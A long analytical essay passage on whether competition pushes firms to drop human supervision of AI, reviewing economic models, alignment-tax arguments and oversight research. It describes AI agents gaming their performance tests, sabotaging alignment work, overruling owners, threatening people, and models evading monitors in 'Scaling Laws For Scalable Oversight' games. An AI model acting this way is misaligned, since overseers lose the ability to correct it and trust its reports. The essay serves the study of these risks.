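Part of this dispute is about words. Critch prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against rounding "very nearly aligned" up to "aligned", because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. That is true, but a firm that gets 99.99% of a million decisions right has made a hundred mistakes, which it may survive if someone can correct them.

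Another commenter suggested that they really disagreed about how much work the check-ins take. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned, and competition is to blame for the missed meetings. If correcting it takes a large part of the effort that went into training it, Christiano's diagnosis fits better. The answer may be different for a system that schedules deliveries and one that negotiates mergers.

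They also disagreed about how strong the competitive pressure is. Christiano thought that caring about people is only a very small disadvantage. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income when the average person saves 99%, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller, about 31%.) Critch agreed that the long-run disadvantage is tiny but worried about the early years. He imagined a faction in one country that puts efficiency above everything else, in steps too small to make governments negotiate. The country pulls ahead, and its rival encourages a similar faction to keep up. Christiano asked why this faction would beat people who care about other things but invest just as shrewdly. Critch answered that the easiest way to gain influence would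 often be to copy the faction or invest in it. Christiano noted that this assumes the faction is already ahead.

Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubted that governments would let this happen. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan then had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of about $130 trillion. He argued that a handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, and that aligned AI advisers would tell their leaders the alternative was death. He thought competition was dangerous mainly because it leads people to give badly aligned systems too much freedom. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would progressively give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. He put the chance of a world takeover from a single source at about 3%.

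Christiano has to assume that owners can get AI that stays aligned without constant checking and makes them only slightly less competitive, and that they will listen to it. The first assumption resembles his *strategy-stealing assumption*, that people with aligned AI can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence. Critch has to assume that alignment remains partial, that each step is too small to cause alarm, and that boards and governments fail to agree even with excellent advice. Critch's assumptions are easier to accept while AI systems still need checking, as they do now, but will become much harder to accept if alignment research succeeds.

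### Whether the owners keep control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a similar objection about wealth. If people stop earning wages and AI systems don't earn any, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition gives these owners a reason to let machines invest their money without oversight, but no reason to let the machines keep it. A few people would become extremely powerful, which is bad but would not disempower everyone. The notes estimate that scenarios in which alignment succeeds and everyone still loses power are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

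According to the notes, handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. If it went badly, a slow decline would leave time to respond, and the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would have truthful advisers and strong reasons to resist being pushed aside.

Jan Kulveit replied that property is worth only what a state will enforce, and that the person nominally in charge of an institution often serves it more than it serves them. British officials have collected customs duties in the monarch's name since about the 13th century, but the monarch no longer has any real say in how much they collect or what happens to the money. An AI system working for a ministry would be loyal to the ministry, and the minister might just rubber-stamp the system's decisions. Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud made a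 related comparison in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections, yet it mostly missed out on the new wealth.

One commenter objected that the way kings lost power was closer to a violent takeover than to a gradual drift. Charles I and Louis XVI were both fighting their parliaments when they lost power, and both were executed. The aristocracy is the better comparison, although many aristocrats stayed rich for generations, which is roughly what the notes predict for today's owners.

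The notes also include an attempt at the most convincing version of the opposing case. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several countries, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models. People gain an advantage by using slightly misaligned AI systems, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as the belief that machines deserve resources for their own projects. Cautious people start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. This version is more plausible than the bare claim that competition disempowers everyone, but it requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for years. That seems unlikely, according to the notes, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment. Those systems would either make real progress or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is a more familiar danger.

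### Resistance and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. He thinks both accounts assume people would put up with too much. They include feedback loops in which each harm makes the next one worse, but he says they leave out those in which harm provokes a reaction that reduces it.

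There have been many such reactions before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently. He uses the term "social singularity" for the possibility that the expectation of very powerful AI could by itself cause enough upheaval to redirect or stop its development before it arrives.

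He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect, that today's protests are too small to stop the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also concedes that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and he does not specify when each kind of resistance would succeed.

His charge is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and regulation, but argue that AI-equipped police and corporate lobbying would weaken them. Critch's third story includes strict regulators and a campaign to shut the production web down, and both fail. The disagreement is about how strong resistance would be, and when. The screenwriters could bargain because the studios still needed them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about why institutions serve people, strikes will become less effective as machines take over the work, so resistance has its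 best chance early.

The Price equation gives a rough estimate of how much resistance people would need. If autonomous and supervised agents were equally common and the autonomous ones had a 20% copying advantage, people would have to return one in twelve autonomous copies to supervision in every generation to hold the balance. With a 40% advantage they would have to return one in seven, and with a tenfold advantage, 45%.

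## The view that supervision pays for itself

Some writers, mostly computer scientists and economists, think firms have selfish reasons to keep people in charge, because a firm that cannot control its AI will lose money, customers and eventually its insurance. Even rare failures can cancel a large advantage in speed if each one is expensive enough, as the earlier comparison of speeds showed. Writers who expect competition to take decisions away from people instead treat supervision as a cost that firms carry until they can no longer afford it.

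### Poorly controlled AI as bad business

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that AI systems will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely, but they doubt that firms will hand over power to systems they can't control, because such systems will be "too error prone to make business sense". They expect people to stay in charge mainly because of market forces, with regulation in support. A growing share of jobs would then consist of controlling AI systems and specifying what they should do, much as factory workers now monitor assembly lines and deal with breakdowns.

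They concede a good deal to Christiano. They say a person who must approve every action usually either becomes a rubber stamp or loses out to a less safe competitor. They regard this as an extreme form of oversight and prefer cheaper ones, such as periodic audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something looks wrong, circuit breakers that halt a system at a preset threshold, and reversible actions. They expect the market to preserve a human on the loop, who supervises the system without approving each action.

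Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Christiano about whether this kind of oversight stays effective as the work gets faster and harder. They think human slowness matters in only a few areas. In one of these, controlling nuclear reactors, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. This view was easier to believe before OpenAI's agents worked out their Navier–Stokes proof far faster than anyone could follow.

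They also think that the way firms adopt technology filters out dangerous systems. A firm tries a system on minor decisions before trusting it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and redesign it. This process should catch systems that fail early and visibly. But in Hendrycks's account, a good record also leads firms to stop checking, and a record on small decisions may be a poor guide to large ones.

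The main evidence for this view is from driverless cars. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture, and it leads the industry in safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax, and Uber had to sell it. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of this difference in fortunes. But the sample is small, and regulators revoked Cruise's licence, so the episode is better evidence that markets and regulators together reward safety than that markets alone do.

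Social media is their example of a market that failed. Companies arguably neglected the safety of the algorithms that choose what users see, and competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on those algorithms even more. It is hard to hold any company responsible for the harm because researchers still dispute what harm the algorithms do, whereas people can usually tell whose car was at fault in a crash.

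Races to cut corners on safety were common in the American garment, meatpacking, steamboat and mining industries. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, they happened because the harm fell on workers and customers who had no good way to judge the danger, and they ended when regulation made the firms pay for it. The same reasoning leads them to expect little racing between countries over civilian uses of AI, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor's analysis does not cover military AI.

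Writing with three colleagues in *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter named after the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) have since conceded that there is mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help. They still criticised Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google had released neither the code nor the logs.

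They also distinguish their arguments about jobs from those about safety. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they say that organisations' slow adoption of AI limits its effect on employment, but that attackers don't have to wait for any organisation to adopt it. Attackers have no market incentive to supervise their AI carefully.

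Their business argument now rests mainly on reliability. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper, whose authors include Kapoor and Narayanan, that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy because reliability has lagged. An agent that is usually right but fails unpredictably still needs supervision. If reliability catches up, firms will have less reason to pay for supervision, unless the remaining failures are very expensive.

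### Weak links

Economists have a more general reason to expect human work to keep its value. In many kinds of production every step has to work, so the worst step limits the whole. Suppose a job has ten steps and earns $1,000 only if all of them succeed. Machines do nine of the steps and a person does the tenth. If each machine step succeeds 80% of the time, all nine succeed only about 13% of the time (0.8⁹), and raising the person's success rate by five percentage points is worth about $7. If each machine step succeeds 99.9% of the time, the same improvement is worth about $50, roughly seven times as much, because the other nine steps almost always succeed.

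The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such steps *weak links*. According to Catalini, Hui and Wu's *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Jones and Tonetti find that automation can cause explosive growth only once every weak link is gone. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that verification is the ultimate weak link. Even if AI does 99% of the work, they say, the 1% that is essential human oversight holds back the rest.

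This is the same bottleneck that Christiano described, but here it makes the person valuable. It also makes replacing the person valuable, so a weak link protects a human job only while nothing else can do it. Approval also differs from most other steps because work can go ahead without it. Unlike a car with no engine, a car that nobody inspected can still leave the factory, and it may run well for years. The weak-link argument therefore applies to checking only where someone notices, and minds, that it is missing.

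### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini and colleagues build their model around this problem. They line up all the tasks in the economy from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1) and give each task two costs:

*c*ₐ(*i*) = *i*/*K* to automate it, and

*c*ₕ(*i*) = *w* · *t*(*i*)/*S* to verify the result.

*K* is computing power combined with reusable knowledge, *w* is the wage and *S* is people's accumulated experience. The delay *t*(*i*) is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, which is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a venture capital investment. Firms can profitably automate a task if *c*ₐ is below the wage, and can afford to verify it if *c*ₕ is below a budget *B*.

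Doubling *K* halves the cost of automating each task. The cost of verification falls only if people gain experience, which is slow, or find ways to learn the results of the work sooner. The two thresholds divide work into four zones. The shares in the table assume that people can afford to verify half of all tasks, and that how hard a task is to automate is unrelated to how hard it is to verify.

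| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Share when machines can cheaply do 40% of tasks | Share at 80% | Share at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| Pure tacit | No | No | 30% | 10% | 0% |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that machines can cheaply do minus the share that people can afford to verify. In the example it grows from −10 percentage points to 30 and then 50. Even when the gap is −10, a fifth of all tasks are already in the runaway-risk zone. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that runaway risk depends on the size of that zone.

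They think the first popular AI products fit this pattern. People adopted chatbots, image generators and tools for writing short pieces of code early because they could judge the results in seconds. Longer and more important tasks take longer to judge, which moves them towards the runaway-risk zone.

The formula for verification probably overstates the cost of slow feedback. It values the whole delay at the expert's wage, on the grounds that the expert remains responsible until the outcome is known. But a venture capitalist who approves an investment can do plenty of other work over the next ten years. A firm that spreads its risk over thousands of decisions may also pay much less per decision than the formula implies.

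The supply of people who can verify may shrink too. In the model, people gain experience from routine work or from practising on simulated cases, and it fades at a rate *d*. Experience settles at *S* = (*T*ₘ + *T*ₛ)/*d*, where *T*ₘ is time spent on routine work and *T*ₛ is time spent practising. If AI takes over half of the routine work and nobody practises, experience eventually halves, and so does the longest delay that people can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues cite a finding that employment of workers aged 22 to 25, who would otherwise become the next generation of experts, fell by 16% in relative terms in occupations exposed to AI. Today's experts also make corrections that become training data for the systems that replace them.

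The model also has an equation for alignment, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a constant gap Δ and a constant share of human time *T* spent on steering and verification, alignment settles at

τ = *T*/(*T* + *η*Δ),

where *η* measures how readily the AI drifts when nobody can check it. With *η* = 1 and a gap of 30 points, alignment settles at 25% if people spend a tenth of their time on oversight, and at about 63% if they spend half. These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has estimated *η*. The equation also assumes that AI systems drift unless people keep correcting them. Christiano would say that such systems were never aligned in the first place, and if researchers could bring *η* close to zero, most of this problem would disappear.

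### When it pays not to check

Suppose an unchecked task does $1,000 of damage on average, and a $200 check would prevent it. A firm that has to pay for all the damage will buy the check. If the firm expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage, the check would save it $100 but cost $200, so it will skip the check. The firm will supervise only if it expects to pay for more than 20% of the damage.

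In the model, the firm chooses its verification budget *B* to minimise

*C*(*B*) + *ℓ*(1 − τ)(1 − *s*(*B*))*L*.

*C* is spending on verification, *L* is the amount of AI labour and *s* is the share of it that people can verify. In the second term, *ℓ* is the price the firm pays for misaligned work that nobody has verified, and the part after *ℓ* represents that work. The firm increases its verification budget until one more dollar saves only a dollar of liability. When *ℓ* is close to zero, the budget falls to the minimum. Better alignment also lowers the budget, because there is less damage to prevent.

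Catalini and colleagues point out that a firm's verification also benefits its competitors, who can use the tools, precedents and safety knowledge it produces. And if buyers can't tell verified work from unverified work, they won't pay extra for verification, so careful firms lose business to cheaper ones. If a firm uses one AI to verify another, the two may share the same blind spots, in which case the firm would report that people control more of its work than they really do. Catalini and colleagues recommend using models from different families for this reason.

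The equations favour supervision from the start because unverified AI work adds nothing to output, even when it is perfectly good. This is an odd way to model an autonomous firm whose agents are right 99.9% of the time. The paper's description of the market makes the temptation to leave work unverified obvious, but the formal model understates it.

### Why verification may still be a firm's best asset

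Catalini and colleagues still call verification a company's most defensible production technology. Once anyone can rent capable agents cheaply, having them is no advantage. Rivals will find it much harder to match years of records of what went wrong, experts who know what to look for, and enough money to compensate customers when an agent fails. A firm with these assets can sell guaranteed results, perhaps charging a fee for each task plus a premium that depends on how hard the task is to verify.

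The advantage from better verification can grow over time, because fewer losses make insurance and borrowing cheaper, which lets the firm expand faster than competitors that use similar models. This is most likely in finance, healthcare and aviation, because regulators there already require audits and hold someone accountable for errors. In lightly regulated markets, firms can launch products early, let customers bear the first failures and invest in verification only if their reputation suffers.

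So the same model predicts that some firms will profit from supervision and others from avoiding it, depending on whether a failure is expensive for the firm and whether customers can recognise good verification. A hospital buying diagnostic software can demand test results and a guarantee, but someone reading a free AI-written news summary can't demand either.

### Prices as a restraint on the agents

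Could markets keep AI agents in check without any supervisors? Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines this in a model of agents that misuse their owners' computing power. In Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, each firm's agent divides its capacity *A* between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as gaming the tests that measure its performance. The owner knows what the agent values but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses the diverted amount *b* to maximise

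*m* · Π(*A* − *b*) + *ψ* log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

Here Π is the firm's profit and *m* is the share of it the owner can expect to keep, allowing for the risk of disaster. The last term is the agent's reward for the unauthorised task, with constants *ψ* and *b*₀. Each extra unit the agent diverts adds less reward, so the agent stops once another unit would reduce expected profit by more than it would increase the reward.

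Now suppose agents everywhere divert more. Workers have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer of them and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agents more to lose by diverting it. For example, suppose 1% more labour raises output by 0.6% and 1% more useful AI raises it by 0.3%. Halving the amount of useful AI then raises the profit from an additional unit by 62%, compared with only 19% if wages didn't change.

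A shared risk of disaster weakens this restraint. Pinter assumes that total diversion raises the probability *q* of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. If a fraction *ρ* of output survives, then *m* = 1 − *q* + *ρq*. The agent keeps its test score whether or not the disaster happens, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive by comparison. Suppose a disaster would destroy 80% of output. If halving useful AI also creates a 30% chance of disaster, the return on useful work rises by 23% instead of 62%. With a 50% chance, the return falls slightly, so diversion makes further diversion more attractive.

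The economy can then settle into one of two states. In one, agents divert little, the risk is low and useful work pays well. In the other, agents divert a lot because useful work is hardly worth doing when everyone expects a disaster. When Pinter holds the risk fixed, only one state is possible.

The restraint depends heavily on the assumption that agents value their firm's profits. An agent that cared only about its test score would divert everything, regardless of wages. The restraint also works partly at the expense of workers, whose lower wages make useful AI more profitable.

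In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification that makes diversion less attractive to their agents. If every firm spends more on it, agents do more useful work and wages rise, which lowers the profit from useful AI and partly undoes the improvement. Moving some spending from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off, but firms have to make the shift together. In the one-sector version, investors may build too much AI capacity because each ignores its own effect on the common risk. With two sectors, that result can reverse. In one example, expanding AI in the production of consumer devices makes software relatively scarce and expensive, so software agents do more useful work.

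To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values. Their central answers imply a single outcome with relatively little diversion, but their adverse scenarios imply much larger losses. These answers are the models' guesses about how AI systems behave, so they are weak evidence of how strong the restraint would be in practice.

### Foresight is not enough

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows that firms could fully see the damage they are doing together and still carry on. In its model of layoffs, a firm that replaces workers with AI saves on wages, but the workers then have less to spend on what all the firms sell.

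Suppose that there are *N* identical firms. Automating a task saves a firm *s* and reduces total spending by *ℓ*, which here means lost sales and not a price for liability. Since the firms share the market equally, the one that automates loses only *ℓ*/*N*. Each successive task is harder to automate, at a rate *k*. A firm therefore automates a share

(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

of its tasks, whereas the share that would maximise the firms' combined profits is

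(*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 and *k* = 1. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income elsewhere, and workers spend half of what they earn on the industry's products. Then *s* = 0.7 and *ℓ* = 0.35. A monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks. Two competing firms would each automate about 53%, and ten would each automate about 67%. As the number of firms grows, the share would approach 70%, twice what is best for them collectively.

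Each firm's choice is best for it whatever the others do, so better information doesn't help and a voluntary agreement won't hold. More productive AI increases the excess automation. Of the policies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider, only a tax on automation removes the excess completely, and the tax must equal the loss that a firm imposes on the others. The basic model assumes that wages are fixed and that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, but relaxing these assumptions doesn't eliminate the excess.

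The same arithmetic applies to supervision when firms share a loss. If an unsupervised AI causes a scandal that costs 20 similar firms a combined $100 million in lost trust, the firm responsible bears about $5 million of it. That firm will skip any supervision that costs more than $5 million, even though the industry as a whole would save money by spending $50 million to avoid the scandal.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who find that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people an incentive to oversee it well becomes prohibitively expensive. A reviewer who finds one mistake in every 10,000 decisions has little reason to look hard, and the manager can barely tell a careful reviewer from a careless one. This weakens the hope that greater reliability will let supervised firms keep up by checking less often, because the remaining checks may be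 the ones that people do worst.

### Who bears the loss

The case for supervision also depends on what firms could earn without it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, by the economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs, compares AI that can work by itself with AI that can only assist people. In their model, less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass difficult problems to more knowledgeable ones. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, partly because AI that can work alone can also assist, so the economy has more ways to use it. The most knowledgeable people gain most from autonomous AI, while the least knowledgeable gain most from AI that only assists.

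This doesn't contradict the claim that supervision can pay, because the AI in their model causes no accidents that hurt outsiders. But it does mean that supervision is worth its cost only if it prevents enough losses. Whether a firm will pay for it depends on how much of those losses the firm itself would suffer. Catalini and colleagues represent this by the price of liability, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas by the firm's market share. In Pinter's model, investors ignore their own contribution to the common risk.

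Together, the models imply that markets reward supervision when firms bear the losses from their own mistakes. Zillow's home-buying business collapsed in 2021 after its pricing algorithm overvalued houses, and Zillow bore much of the loss. A company in that position has a strong reason to employ someone who can question the algorithm. Markets are much worse at rewarding supervision when the harm is slow, hard to trace or spread over many people, as with recommendation algorithms.

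They also do worse when the harm is very large, because a firm can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs an AI system with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 million a year, and that is the most it would rationally spend each year to remove the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a version of this problem. They write that it is little consolation that a careless company will eventually go out of business if the company is so powerful that it might take civilisation down with it.

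## The view that trustworthy AI makes supervision unnecessary

Christiano wanted AI systems that work for their owners and are nearly as effective as the best alternative, so that owners could let them run at full speed with very little checking, rather than slowing them down until people could follow. Autonomous operations would still outcompete supervised ones under this plan, but they would serve their owners.

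### Paying once per model

Whether the plan works depends on the alignment tax. If the tax is close to zero, nobody has a competitive reason to prefer unaligned AI. At the opposite extreme, described in LessWrong's entry *alignment tax*, aligning a system destroys all its performance, so developers must choose between unaligned AI and no AI. Christiano says that if the tax is between these extremes, companies and governments can be willing to accept it, or researchers can reduce it. He has worked mostly on reducing it.

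In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike divides alignment taxes into lost performance, the cost of developing an aligned system, and the delay before its release. He says these taxes matter because they discourage companies from using alignment methods, especially in highly competitive markets.

Alignment can be much cheaper than supervision because a developer pays for it once per model and can spread the cost over every copy, while a supervised firm pays again for every decision. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on aligning a model whose copies then work for a total of 10 billion hours, or a little over a million copies running for a year. Alignment adds half a cent to each hour, compared with 5 cents for the overstretched reviewer of a thousand machines in the earlier example.

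Lost performance is more dangerous, because even a small difference in growth rates compounds. *The case for a negative alignment tax* raises the possibility that alignment could pay for itself, which would give even a selfish developer a reason to invest in it. This is plausible when alignment fixes faults that customers notice, such as an assistant misunderstanding them, but less so when it fixes faults they never see.

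### Copying an unaligned AI

Many people expect a fiercely competitive AI economy to eliminate whatever doesn't help its members compete, such as art and leisure. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* asks whether the same reasoning should make people pessimistic about any plan in which aligned AI has to compete with unaligned AI, since the aligned AI also has to look after people.

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, gives a reason for more optimism. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*. This means resources that are useful for many different goals, such as money, land or computing power. People need flexibility because they haven't yet worked out what they want in the long run.

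Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide themselves into 99 coalitions with 1% each, and each coalition could copy whatever the unaligned AI does, including any better strategy it finds later. All 100 players are then in the same position, so each can expect 1% of the eventual influence, and people can expect 99% in total. The coalitions could do even better by cooperating to shut the unaligned AI down.

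The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow the same strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. Real competition is only roughly symmetric, and nobody has proved that the assumption holds.

Even if the assumption holds, people are only assured of keeping the share they start with. If developers deploy systems that they wrongly believe to be aligned, those systems may already be managing most of the 99%. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, commented that "assumption" was a misleading word for something researchers would have to work to make true. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, but agreed that the research goal needed a better name.

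### Where the symmetry breaks

Christiano discusses many ways the assumption could fail. The most obvious is that researchers fail to solve alignment. Unaligned AI systems would then think better than any system people could trust, and people could not copy strategies they were unable to discover or understand.

An unaligned AI might also threaten to kill people with, say, an engineered virus that does nothing to machines. People may have no equivalent threat, because the AI is less fragile than they are. Copying matters less once one side can destroy what both are competing for.

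People also care about the present. If they start with 99% of all resources and use half of their share for current enjoyment while the unaligned AI invests everything, they will hold 98% of the invested resources. If they start with 50%, they will hold 33%. Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage for the AI. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of what the future might have offered, particularly if they would have cared more about the long term after thinking it through.

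Other people don't try at all. Christiano wrote in the comments that he was particularly worried about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time", and that this failure probably belonged in his post. If this happened in the example above, some of the 99 coalitions would change sides.

### Obedience and long-term success

Wei Dai's main objection concerns *corrigibility*, the property of an AI that lets its user correct it. Christiano wanted AI systems to respect their users' short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in control. But users make mistakes, and a corrigible AI would act on those too. Suppose an unaligned AI starts buying obscure mineral rights for reasons no person can follow. A corrigible AI whose user thinks this is a waste of money won't buy any, and its user falls behind. Wei Dai therefore saw a basic conflict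 between respecting a person's short-term preferences and competing successfully in the long run.

Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like "make me money, and make sure that I stay in control of the company and its profits", which is broader than "start a car company". An AI with the broader instruction could buy the mineral rights.

Wei Dai then quoted Christiano's earlier description of an AI that learns narrow aims, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, rather than pursuing wildly different aims to serve the user's long-term values. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using a narrow meaning of "short-term preferences" to argue that the AI was safe and a broad one to argue that it was competitive.

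Christiano said that the narrow examples described steps in training, which were never meant to produce an AI more capable than its overseer. The AI that people eventually deployed would learn from an even smarter AI and would know which resources were worth having. It would also follow its user's preferences "on reflection", roughly what the user would want after thinking carefully. Another commenter, Issa Rice, was still confused and listed six ways in which a preference could be short or long.

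This makes the AI more competitive but reduces human control. An AI that acts on what its owner would want after reflection may have to overrule what the owner wants now. Christiano thought that an AI with a good enough understanding of people should be right on average when it does this. But the owner may not be able to tell whether the AI is overruling them for their own good or for purposes of its own.

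### The price of staying in charge

Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument reply that owners with aligned AI representatives could stay in control while giving up little. The representative can pursue wealth and power exactly as an unaligned AI would, as long as it lets its owner decide how to use them in the end. It also has to keep its owner alive, but feeding everyone costs only around 1% of world GDP today. Giving everyone today's standard of living costs roughly all of today's GDP, but would cost only 1% of the GDP of an economy a hundred times larger.

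Defenders of the argument answer with an example of two rival teams of people and AI systems. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks its AI to do the same, on the condition that the team's people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, the defenders expect it to be team A, whose people are no longer in control. The critics object that both teams might survive, and that with an aligned AI the condition barely reduces team B's power, so team B would survive nearly half the time even if only one team could.

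The critics' own estimate is much worse if alignment is unsolved. Suppose team B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind team A to three months ahead, and it stops for a month to work on alignment, with a 50% chance of success. It stays ahead only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of one in three. The chance that team B wins with an aligned AI is then one in six, compared with one in two if aligning its AI had required no extra work.

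The critics think that team B has to make this sacrifice only once. The defenders expect it to have to keep making it, because confirming that an AI is aligned will take a lot of resources even if the AI is aligned, and rivals who skip the checks will move faster. They also imagine an honest AI telling its owners that it can build a successor that will beat the competition but has only a 90% chance of being aligned. If the owners accept seven such offers in a row, the chance that every successor is aligned is 48%.

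In the AXRP interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano said that failure might make the people nominally in charge feel like someone who is very rich on paper and gives instructions to subordinates, but somehow nothing ever happens, and who can't find out whom to hold accountable. Owners would need to notice this while they can still replace the subordinates.

### AI systems as supervisors

Christiano's plan therefore still needs some supervision, especially during training. People would set the aims and check samples of the work, while AI systems checked the rest. In a simple version, developers use other AI systems to evaluate a random sample of an AI's decisions. If the evaluations are good enough, a decision gets a low score whenever the AI knows that people would reject it on reflection, so training favours an AI that tries to make good decisions.

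The sample can be fairly small, because the AI can't tell which decisions the developers will pick. The quality of the evaluations matters more. If a flawed plan looks better to the evaluators than a sound one, a larger sample trains the AI more thoroughly to propose flawed plans. Christiano gives a hard case in which an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument that no person can follow. The owner can approve the design and see what happens, or reject it and give up everything the AI can do that people don't understand.

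AI checkers must also raise few false alarms. Suppose a thousand machines make a million decisions a day, ten of them bad, and the checkers catch nine of the ten. If they also flag one good decision in every thousand, the human supervisor receives about 1,009 warnings and has 29 seconds for each, which is no better than before. The supervisor would have about 48 minutes for each warning if the checkers flagged only one good decision in a million.

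One way to divide the work is to send people the cases on which the AI checker is least confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) found that this worked better for checking facts than using people or AI alone. People relied too heavily on an AI assistant when it showed them its verdict, explanation and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. But as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) points out, sorting cases by the AI's confidence may never send people the answers it is confident about but gets wrong.

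Even the cases that reach people can be difficult. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Showing people its two leading answers made them considerably more accurate on the questions it had answered correctly, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on the others.

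### How far weaker overseers can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well oversight works when the overseer is less capable than the system it oversees. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They measured general ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, based here on people's votes between models' answers. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against a model rated 400 points higher.

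| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

These estimates allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next stage. Oversight generally succeeds less often as the gap in strength between the two models widens. The figure for debate is much higher than the others but barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time.

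More encouragingly, greater general ability helped the overseer more than its opponent in every game except Backdoor Code. There, it helped the attacker more, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked; the working backdoors were no harder to detect. However, the games are simple, and the models that acted deceptively had been told to. A model with a real reason to deceive may behave quite differently.

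Repeated oversight also has to succeed every time. If each round of oversight carries a chance *p* of permanently losing control, and rounds are τ years apart, the chance of still being in control after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^(*t*/τ). With one round a year, that chance falls to half in under seven years if *p* is 10%, and in about 69 years if *p* is 1%.

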